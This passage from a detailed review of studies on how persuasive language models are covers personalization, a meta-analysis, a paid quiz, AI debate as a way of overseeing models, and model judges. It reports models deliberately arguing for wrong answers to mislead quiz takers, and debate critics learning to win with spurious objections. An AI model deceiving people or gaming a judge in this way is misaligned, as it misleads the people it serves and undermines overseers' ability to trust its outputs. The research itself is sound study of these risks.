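Earlier work had also left it unclear whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. The preprint cites one study in which GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when tailored to the reader, another in which tailored messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential, and a third in which ads rewritten to suit the reader's personality had a slight advantage.

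In a small later experiment, personalization seemed to make the model less persuasive. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. Each person took part in four debates and read two written arguments, each on a different topic. Unlike in the GPT-4 experiment, participants argued for the side they favored. The personal information was also richer and included their profession and the results of a short personality test.

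| Condition | Average change toward the persuader (7-point scale) | Share who moved toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 43% |
| Debate with personal information | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 44% |
| Debate with both | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51% |
| Argument written by a human | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32% |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 46% |

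The ± figures are 95% margins of error, and they are so wide that even the ranges around the highest and lowest averages overlap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that personalization backfires, and it doesn't support a large benefit either. Timm and colleagues noticed that when the model had personal information, much of its reply was sympathy and restatement of the participant's view, which left less room for facts.

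The study's best condition combined personal information with invented statistics, but it also had three copies of the model discuss each reply privately before one of them wrote it. The higher score could come from this planning, from statistics better tailored to the opponent, or from chance. The study also included no debates between humans, so its comparison with humans is between a live debate and a written text. The study that compared chatbots with a campaign video had a similar mismatch.

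The GPT-4 result is also easily misstated. Timm and colleagues, for example, summarize it as models being about 80% more persuasive when given their opponent's demographics. The 80% was an increase in odds relative to human debaters, not relative to the same model without that information.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* later reported a much larger test, covering 19 models, in which personalization added little. Together, these results make a small average benefit from personalization more likely than a large one. They don't show whether a model would be more persuasive with detailed knowledge of a person, such as her past conversations, than with a few lines of demographics.

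### An average of seven studies

By 2025 there were enough experiments for researchers to start combining them. Noels and colleagues had concluded from their survey that models frequently matched or exceeded humans. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) calculated the average difference between models and humans. They found seven studies that compared the two directly and reported enough statistics to work out the size of the difference. These studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate estimates.

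The studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A positive value means the model was more persuasive. The pooled estimate was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a typical spread of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point. The gap between personalized GPT-4 and human debaters in the preprint was 0.36 points, with a spread of about 1.2, which gives a *g* of roughly 0.3.

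On average, the studies show no clear difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. A broader review of 121 experiments, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found AI about as persuasive as people overall. But that review included robot journalists and AI doctors, among others, so it doesn't measure the same thing.

The seven studies themselves have little in common:

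| Model | What people received | What counted as persuasion | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Messages in favor of vaccination | Rated effectiveness of the message | 1,245 |
| GPT-3 | Propaganda texts | Agreement with a claim | 4,116 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Messages about policy | Support for the policy | 1,608 |
| GPT-4 | Stories about health | Support for a policy, or intended behavior | 734 |
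| GPT-4 | Timed debates (Salvi and colleagues) | Change in agreement | 600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversations during a quiz | Giving the answer the persuader wanted | 708 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversations about politics | Change in agreement | 8,411 |

The first study measured only the rated effectiveness of the message, which is a proxy for persuasion. Four of the seven studies used texts that readers could not reply to, and three used live exchanges. The human persuaders ranged from people who wrote a single text to people who argued in real time.

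The results differ accordingly. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation among the estimates is not due to chance differences between samples. The narrow interval around 0.02 is compatible with this variation because it describes how precisely they know the average, not how far a single study may lie from it. If a model beat humans by 0.2 in half of all settings and lost by 0.2 in the other half, the average would be zero even though no setting had a difference of zero.

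Hölbling and colleagues examined what might explain the differences between studies. The model, the topic, and the choice between a conversation and a single message each made no significant difference when tested separately. Together, the three factors seemed to explain 82% of the variation. But the combined calculation estimates six quantities from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data.

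The disadvantage of single messages grew from 0.05 to 0.49 once the other factors were included, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, a more capable successor. This is probably because the factors overlap. All the results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all those for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. With so few studies, no calculation can reliably separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

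The average also combines different generations of models. The earliest results tended to favor humans, and the estimate moved toward zero as newer studies were added. Hölbling and colleagues caution that this may reflect the shift from single messages to conversations as much as better models. Their search ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model they included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimate can't be used to predict how a model from 2026 would do against the same crowd workers, let alone professionals.

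## Persuasion on questions with a correct answer

On a factual question, such as who painted *The Scream*, researchers know which answer is correct, whereas nobody can say whether a participant in the GPT-4 debates was right to change her mind about school uniforms. Researchers can therefore tell some persuaders to argue for the correct answer and others to argue for a wrong one, and measure persuasion toward truth and toward error separately. They can also record accuracy, the share of persuadees or judges who end up with the correct answer. Accuracy falls when a persuader succeeds in arguing for a wrong answer, and it is zero if everyone is convinced.

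### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured persuasion with a ten-question quiz. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each question had two answer options. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one ("Port Vila" or "Port Alba" as the capital of Vanuatu), and some asked for a forecast, such as whether gas in California would be cheaper on a given day.

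For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The GPT-4 debates had no such payments, so their human debaters had less reason to try hard.

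Compliance is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. It was 67.5% when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when the persuader was human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) when persuaders argued for the correct answer and 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) when they argued for the wrong one.

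| Persuader argued for | Persuader | Compliance | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Claude | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 (8.3 to 16.1) |
| Correct answer | Human | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 (3.9 to 11.7) |
| Wrong answer | Claude | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 (−20.2 to −10.0) |
| Wrong answer | Human | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 (−12.9 to −2.7) |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so most of the high compliance with truthful persuaders would have occurred without any persuasion. The last column shows how much difference the persuaders made, with approximate 95% intervals based on the reported standard errors.

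Compliance with a truthful persuader is higher than accuracy, although the two should match if the persuader always argues for the right answer. The forecasting questions presumably explain the gap. Their answers weren't known yet, and Claude was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct. It could therefore persuade someone of a wrong answer while arguing sincerely.

Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by more than its truthful ones raised it, because most answers were right to begin with. Without help, about 30% of answers were wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments reduced that share by 41%. Its deceptive arguments reduced the 70% that were right by 22%. By this measure, Claude was about twice as effective when it argued for the truth. The quiz may also have made lying hard, since some wrong answers were absurd, as in a question that asked whether Alexander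 Hamilton was a Founding Father or a Formula One driver.

The truth does not always have such an advantage. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models prompted to promote a conspiracy theory changed average belief about as much as models prompted to debunk one. However, debunking was more likely to produce very large changes, and participants who received a correction immediately after a model promoted a theory typically ended up believing it less than they had at the start.

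Average accuracy in the quiz would have hidden nearly all of this effect, because the persuaders changed many answers in both directions and the changes largely canceled out. If a human persuader tells the truth half the time, the quiz taker's expected accuracy is the average of 78.0% and 62.4%, or 70.2%, the same as people achieved alone. With Claude as the persuader, it is 68.8%.

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, in a follow-up experiment without human persuaders. They compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using the two question types that both experiments shared. Compliance with DeepSeek was 6.5 percentage points higher for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but the differences for correct answers and overall were not significant. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than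 the one for Claude.

Both models had permission to deceive, because their instructions described a role-playing game to which the partner had consented and called lying "part of the fun". Liu and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards did not keep the models from misleading people, but the experiment supports this only for models given such reassurance. It provides little evidence about whether the models would agree to deceive someone who had not consented.

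### Claude's lead shrank during the quiz

Claude's lead over human persuaders in compliance was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, leaving roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of the humans and lost its lead by the end. Human persuaders did as well late in the quiz as early on.

The decline came mainly from questions on which the model argued for the wrong answer, where compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question. The decline for correct answers was small and not significant. Quiz takers may have learned to distrust a persuader they had caught arguing for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which someone remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the persuader argued against it. After such a case, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human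 persuaders it barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

Knowledgeable quiz takers are more likely to catch a false claim, and they probably comply less anyway. But that should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Claude's style may also have become familiar. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated phrases and sentence patterns, and it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans. These analyses were exploratory, and none explains why people forgave human persuaders for the same errors.

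### The evidence for conviction

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" that express the highest degree of something. Claude used them more often than humans did, and quiz takers complied more when the persuader used them more. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They used it to estimate how much of Claude's lead would remain if Claude and the humans used maximizers equally often.

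Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7) of the 7.9-point lead in this analysis, or less than a fifth. The estimate for the length of the persuader's messages was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could matter a great deal or not at all. The interval is wide because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14, which left very few conversations for comparing long human messages with short ones from Claude.

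Other results fit this explanation poorly. Claude used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", than humans did, but hedging did not predict compliance. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude and was less persuasive. Maximizers may also accompany some other feature of Claude's writing that persuades people, and later experiments point to the number of checkable claims as a possible explanation. A better test would give quiz takers the same messages with and without the confident words.

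### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the quiz, each person heard from one persuader and had no way of knowing whether it was lying. In 2018, the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding an opponent, so that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If that is true, people could use debate to check answers from systems that know more than they do.

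In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with models that are now several generations old. Two debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge had not read, and each argued for one of two answers to a reading-comprehension question about it. Both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it.

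In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could ask the adviser questions. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate made up for much of the disadvantage of not having read it.

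Khan and colleagues measured a debater's strength by its win rate, with the debaters swapping answers so that neither always had the easier one. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and are equivalent to Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time.

Calculating these ratings does not require knowing the correct answers, which is useful when no human knows them. Khan and colleagues could therefore make debaters more persuasive without telling them what was true. In the most successful method, the debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. With more persuasive models, judges answered more accurately after a debate but less accurately after hearing from a single adviser.

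### Why persuasive debaters can help a judge

The debaters' overall strength cannot explain the improvement, because two copies of the same model argued against each other. What matters is the difference between how well a model argues for a correct answer and how well it argues for a wrong one. If those two ratings are *R* and *W*, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is:

*1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400))*

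If *R* is 50 and *W* is −50, the judge is right 64% of the time. If training raises both ratings by 100, the model becomes much more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy stays at 64%. If training raises *R* by 100 but *W* by only 50, the difference grows to 150 points and accuracy rises to 70%. Khan and colleagues observed this second pattern, in which stronger debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer.

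The verified quotations are a likely reason. The story contains evidence for the correct answer, and a better debater is better at finding it and at showing that the opponent has quoted something out of context. The opponent, however skilled, has less evidence to find. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

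A single adviser has no opponent to point out its errors. Suppose the adviser is correct half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. She is right in 90% of the cases where it is correct and 60% of those where it is wrong, or 75% overall. If a more persuasive adviser raises these acceptance rates to 95% and 65%, her accuracy falls to 65%. If the adviser always convinced her, her accuracy would be 50%. The quiz had the same structure, which is why Claude could be more persuasive than the humans and still leave quiz takers slightly less accurate on average.

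### Later tests of debate

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked a document that the debaters could quote, so debate may have helped partly by revealing its contents. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. On every task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also improved on judges answering alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

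Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps a judge who can see all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a clear benefit, the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

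Choosing the best of 16 drafts also optimizes for persuasiveness less strongly than training a model to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate kept an AI judge reliable as models were trained on its verdicts. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems in a similar way and found that the solutions improved, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. More persuasive debaters therefore help a judge only while finding real errors is the easiest way to win.

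The newest human experiment found a much smaller benefit than Khan and colleagues did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about each topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

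The rise of 16 points is significant, but part of it may be luck. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who reconsider a poor guess tend to do better the second time. After the exchanges, the two groups were only 9 points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance with groups of 92 and 80 judges. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 88% of 2024. Unlike the earlier debaters, these had no hidden text to quote from, and many of the judges began with a belief that favored the wrong answer.

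Debate did not consistently help model judges. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. Gemma 3, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that usually answers correctly without a debate can gain little from one, and half of the arguments in the debate are for the wrong side.

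### Speaking second and arguing against one's own answer

The same group had previously run debates on questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model argues less persuasively for a position it would not choose itself. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, five times each, and counted each model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers call their method relatively weak.

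The models debated each other in two formats, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, chose the winner. In simultaneous debates, each side wrote its argument for the round without seeing the other's. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's new argument. The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models.

The second speaker can respond to all of the opponent's arguments, and its own final argument goes unanswered. Any win rate from sequential debates therefore partly measures speaking order unless each contestant speaks second equally often. If human audiences react as this model judge did, speaking second helped Natarajan against Project Debater, but a single debate can't show by how much.

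All four models were more persuasive, as measured by Elo rating, when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it preferred those against the model's own answer. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to offer more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but add that this may not apply to AI systems. The two results also come from different tests, so they need not agree. Haiku picked the winner of a whole debate, while GPT-5 compared single arguments taken out of their debates.

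A simpler explanation is that Haiku, the judge, had its own leanings. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for that side. Language models learn from similar text, so Haiku probably agreed with the debaters on many of the dilemmas. If so, a model arguing against its own answer was usually arguing against Haiku's too. It would need more evidence and rebuttal to make its case, which could earn it a high rating for quality, but it would still tend to lose.

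The study could separate these explanations by looking only at questions on which the debaters' own answers differ. If a model that favors one side argues for it more persuasively than a model that does not, the judge's leaning cannot explain the difference, since it is the same for both. Without this comparison, the result is weak evidence that models argue badly for what they "disbelieve", and it does not strongly support the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

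### From answer keys to political disputes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge contested factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptical. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two opposing debaters or as a single adviser. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among skeptical judges, debate's advantage over the single adviser was small and not significant.

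In the sessions with a single adviser, the model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the model argued for the right one, but those who started with the right answer still switched 51% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

These results apply to the factual parts of a political dispute, such as whether a tax cut raised employment. That question has an answer, even if economists have trouble finding it. A debate that gives both sides access to reliable evidence might help people judge it, although the improvement in Rahman and colleagues' study was only 7 points. Whether the tax cut was fair depends on how someone weighs competing values. On that question, no evidence favors one side the way the story favored the correct answer, so there is no reason to expect more persuasive debaters to lead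 people to a better conclusion. Researchers can check whether the claims in a political conversation are accurate, but accurate claims can support either side.

Unlike people discussing politics, quiz takers earned money for being right and lost nothing by giving up a guess about the capital of Vanuatu. Liu and colleagues note that people have more reasons to hold on to beliefs that matter to their identity or relationships. Political opinions should therefore be harder to change than quiz answers. But quiz takers complied less with Claude after catching it in an error, and a chatbot discussing whether a tax is fair may never be plainly wrong, so it could lose credibility more slowly in politics than in the quiz.

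Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot hear from one model, with no opponent to answer it. This is closer to the single-adviser setup, in which greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, than to a debate. The evidence that debate can favor the truth is therefore little reassurance about a chatbot that argues for one side. Claude's lead over paid humans is more relevant, because it appeared whether the answer was right or wrong, but measuring that lead on political questions requires experiments on political questions.

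## Judging by formal rules or by another model

Political questions often have no agreed answer to score against, but a debate about them can still have a winner if the rules define one. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate under such rules. They adapted the rules from a formal system Henry Prakken published in 2006, in which a debater loses by giving up her opening position. Crowd workers also judged excerpts from the same debates, so the researchers could compare winning under the rules with seeming persuasive to readers.

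### How a debater loses in PERSUASIO

Debaters write up to five sentences per turn, and a language model labels each sentence as one of six types of move. The type determines how the other side would normally reply.

| Move | What the speaker does | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a statement | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede, question |
| Why | Asks for a justification | Give reasons, make a further claim, retract |
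| Since | Supports a statement with reasons | Ask why about a reason, concede it, question it |
| Question | Asks for the other side's view | Claim the statement or its opposite, retract |
| Concede | Accepts the other side's statement | None |
| Retract | Withdraws her own statement | None |

PERSUASIO also keeps a list of each side's commitments, the statements that side has publicly accepted. A speaker adds to their list by making a claim, giving a reason or conceding an opponent's statement, and removes one of their own statements by retracting it.

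Suppose one side opens with "The government should spend more on hospitals" and the other with "The government should not spend more on hospitals". The second speaker asks why, and the first answers that waiting lists have grown. If the second speaker accepts this, it becomes one of her commitments, but the debate continues. She loses if she concedes the first speaker's opening claim or retracts her own. If neither side has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a human, the result is a draw.

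All 192 debates concerned the trade-offs of government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare in the UK. The human debaters were 13 computer science students at the University of Liverpool, who did not know whether they faced a person or a model. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions. The plain version wrote its replies directly. A multi-agent version drafted several sentences for each permitted move and picked the most persuasive. The third version did the same but also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments. Models debated each other 144 times, students debated models 36 times, and students debated each other 12 times.

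For the crowd ranking, 3,234 people compared pairs of four-turn excerpts, each from a different debate, and chose the excerpt whose first speaker argued more persuasively. The 22 debaters form 231 pairs. For each pair of debaters, Robinson and colleagues drew six pairs of excerpts and had seven people judge each one, which gives 9,702 judgments.

### Bradley–Terry scores

Debaters did not all meet the same opponents, so a simple count of wins would have been unfair. Robinson and colleagues instead fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of results. It gives every debater *i* a strength *θi*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is:

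*p(i beats j) = exp(θi) / (exp(θi) + exp(θj))*

Suppose Ann beats Ben in three of four debates, Ben beats Cal in two of three, and Ann never meets Cal. Only differences in strength matter, so Cal's strength can be set to 0. Ben's is then 0.69, because exp(0.69) is 2 and 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds. Ann's is 1.79, because exp(1.79) is 6 and 6/(6 + 2) is three quarters. The model predicts that Ann would beat Cal 6/(6 + 1) of the time, or 86%. This assumes that one number describes a debater's strength against every opponent, so the prediction would be wrong if Cal were good at answering the kind of argument Ann uses.

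Robinson and colleagues rescaled the scores in their results table so that the weakest debater in each ranking has a score of 0 and the strongest a score of 1. The rescaled scores do not work in this formula, which would give the strongest debater a 73% chance of beating the weakest however large the original difference was. The table therefore shows the order of the debaters but not how often one would beat another.

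### The two rankings

All nine model versions finished ahead of all 13 students in the crowd ranking. In the ranking by formal rules, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places in the results table (six according to the paper's text).

| Debater | Rank by crowd | Rank by rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3 | 4 |
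| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 7 | 11 | 21 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

Human 10 won under the rules but was unremarkable to readers, while Human 4, the readers' favorite student, came third from last under the rules. Adding retrieval raised all three models in the readers' ranking and lowered them in the ranking by rules.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were better at rhetorical polish than at rigorous argument, and that humans showed the opposite pattern. Their table supports only part of this. Under the rules, the models' average rank was 8.0, compared with 13.9 for the students, and students took the bottom eight places. Models held the top nine places in the crowd ranking, so as a group they could not place higher in any other ranking.

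The rules ranked the model above the student in 90 of the 117 student-model pairs, so both rankings favored models overall. Within each group, however, the two rankings disagreed about which debater was better in 39 of the 78 pairs of students and 22 of the 36 pairs of models, about as often as two unrelated rankings would. The study is therefore better evidence that the two measures differ than that models are persuasive but illogical.

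### A stable ranking from raters who disagree

The crowd workers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.188. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so the workers disagreed about 81% as often as they would have by chance.

Many weak preferences can still add up to a stable ranking. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring debater A to debater B, two people will make the same choice only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But each pair of debaters received 42 judgments, and A would win a majority of 42 independent judgments about 88% of the time. Each debater's rank also depends on comparisons with 21 others, or 882 judgments in total, so individual differences in taste largely cancel out.

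Robinson and colleagues found that rankings based only on women's or only on men's judgments reversed no more than 5% of the pairs in the overall ranking. Some of this similarity is automatic, since the overall ranking includes the same judgments. More raters cannot make up for having few debates. Students filled 60 places in the 48 debates that included at least one student, so they averaged fewer than five places each. A new crowd would probably rank these excerpts in much the same order, but the students might rank differently if they debated again.

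### Losing an argument or refusing to concede

PERSUASIO's rules do not test whether a reason supports a claim. A debater loses only by giving way, so one who never gives way gets at least a draw, which counts as half a win. Because a high rank could come from strong arguments or from never giving way, "logical persuasiveness", Robinson and colleagues' name for success under the rules, is a doubtful label.

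PERSUASIO's method of detecting defeat makes this problem worse, because each model labeled its own sentences and so determined whether it had conceded. Robinson and colleagues chose this method because human debaters also have to recognize when they have lost, but they acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others. The instructions for the multi-agent versions also ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves, which gave those versions a reason to avoid them.

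GPT-4o labeled the students' moves, but not very accurately. In a test on 60 sentences, the three models scored about 0.60 to 0.62 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the six moves and has a maximum of 1. They mostly confused "why" with "question", a mistake that does not decide a debate. But even without those two moves, GPT-4o scored only about 0.75, so it may have missed some concessions or marked some that the students did not intend.

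The rules do penalize weak arguments to some extent. A debater asked "why" is supposed to give a reason or withdraw the claim, so someone who argues in good faith and runs out of reasons will eventually lose. If all debaters behaved this way, a win would reflect the quality of the arguments. A neutral judge could read the transcripts and decide which opening claims survived, and comparing those decisions with the recorded wins could show how far this is true. Robinson and colleagues suggest such a comparison for future work.

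People can also concede without changing their minds. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan had 28 people debate a model that followed formal debate rules. The human made a concession in ten of the debates, but only 11% of the participants said they had changed their position. PERSUASIO assigned students their side, so a concession there is even weaker evidence of what they believed.

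The ranking under the rules is also less certain than the one from the crowd because it is based on only 192 results, so Human 10's first place may be partly luck. At most 48 of the 195 possible pairs that include a student debated. The plain version of Mistral Medium never debated a student, so its place above 12 of the 13 students comes from indirect comparisons like the one between Ann and Cal. Robinson and colleagues call their work exploratory and report no significance tests or confidence intervals.

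### Models that argue well and judge poorly

De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models can judge debates. Five professional annotators read transcripts of 51 debates, most of them between a human and a model. They did not know that some of the debaters were models. They assessed the reasons given, scored the arguments and named a winner or a draw. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, then judged the transcripts using the same instructions.

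The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Agreement among the annotators averaged 0.86 on the arguments, but only 0.41 on the winner. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while GPT-4o called 2% draws and two of the other models called none. The annotators' choice of winner matched their own argument scores 73% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the models.

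De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can debate persuasively without understanding the debate. Their evidence for persuasive debating is mixed. Participants rated the rule-guided model's persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5, but the paper gives conflicting figures, 44% and 29%, for how often annotators thought the human had beaten it. The evidence about understanding is indirect, since a judge can understand a debate and still apply a scoring guide differently from the annotators. The result does show that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, were unreliable substitutes for the annotators.

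### DeepDebater's automated judge

Researchers have nevertheless used model judges to support strong claims. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which takes part in American competitive policy debate, where two teams argue over a detailed plan and support nearly every point with quotations from published sources. DeepDebater divides the work among several copies of GPT-4.1 mini, which search more than 3 million such quotations, draft arguments and criticize each other's drafts.

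The researchers simulated 20 debates in which DeepDebater faced opening cases written by humans. A judge based on Google's Gemini named DeepDebater the winner in 17 of them, or 85%. With only 20 debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. Claude and GPT-4.1 judged the same transcripts and gave DeepDebater win rates of 80% and 83%, although no whole number of wins out of 20 gives 83%. Their agreement with Gemini was high, with a kappa of 0.75 for Claude and 0.89 for GPT-4.1.

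Five experienced debate coaches compared only three arguments from DeepDebater with three by humans, giving them average quality scores of 4.32 and 3.65 out of 5, respectively. The coaches did not judge a whole debate, and Roush and colleagues don't mention any human arguing against the system in the simulated rounds. The results suggest that DeepDebater can build good arguments in this specialized format, but they don't show that it persuades people, let alone that it is "superpersuasive". Agreement among the three model judges doesn't show this either, because models can share the same errors.

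### How closely model judges match people

Model judges look more reliable when they rank speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 of the opening speeches from IBM's evaluation of Project Debater. People had already rated these speeches, and some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the sources of the speeches in much the same order as people did.

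Their scores were less similar. Qwen-72B, one of the best judges, gave human speeches about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A researcher who used Qwen-72B to compare humans with GPT-2 would correctly find that the human speeches rated higher, but would greatly overstate the gap.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had five of the best judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them higher than speeches by human experts. No humans rated the new speeches. The researchers had checked the judges only on older machine-written texts and transcripts of spoken human speeches, not on the polished prose of a modern model. The judges' ratings of the new speeches may be right, but their earlier agreement with people does not guarantee this.

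Predicting whether an argument will change someone's mind is harder. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark replies that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of these replies, one that changed the poster's view and one that did not. Eight models read each reply separately and decided whether it would change the view of the person they were playing. They were right 54 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the posters, corrected for chance (kappa), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, considerably lower than their agreement with each other.

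The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. But replies that added new content persuaded people more often, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording helped with people but made no measurable difference to models. Models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

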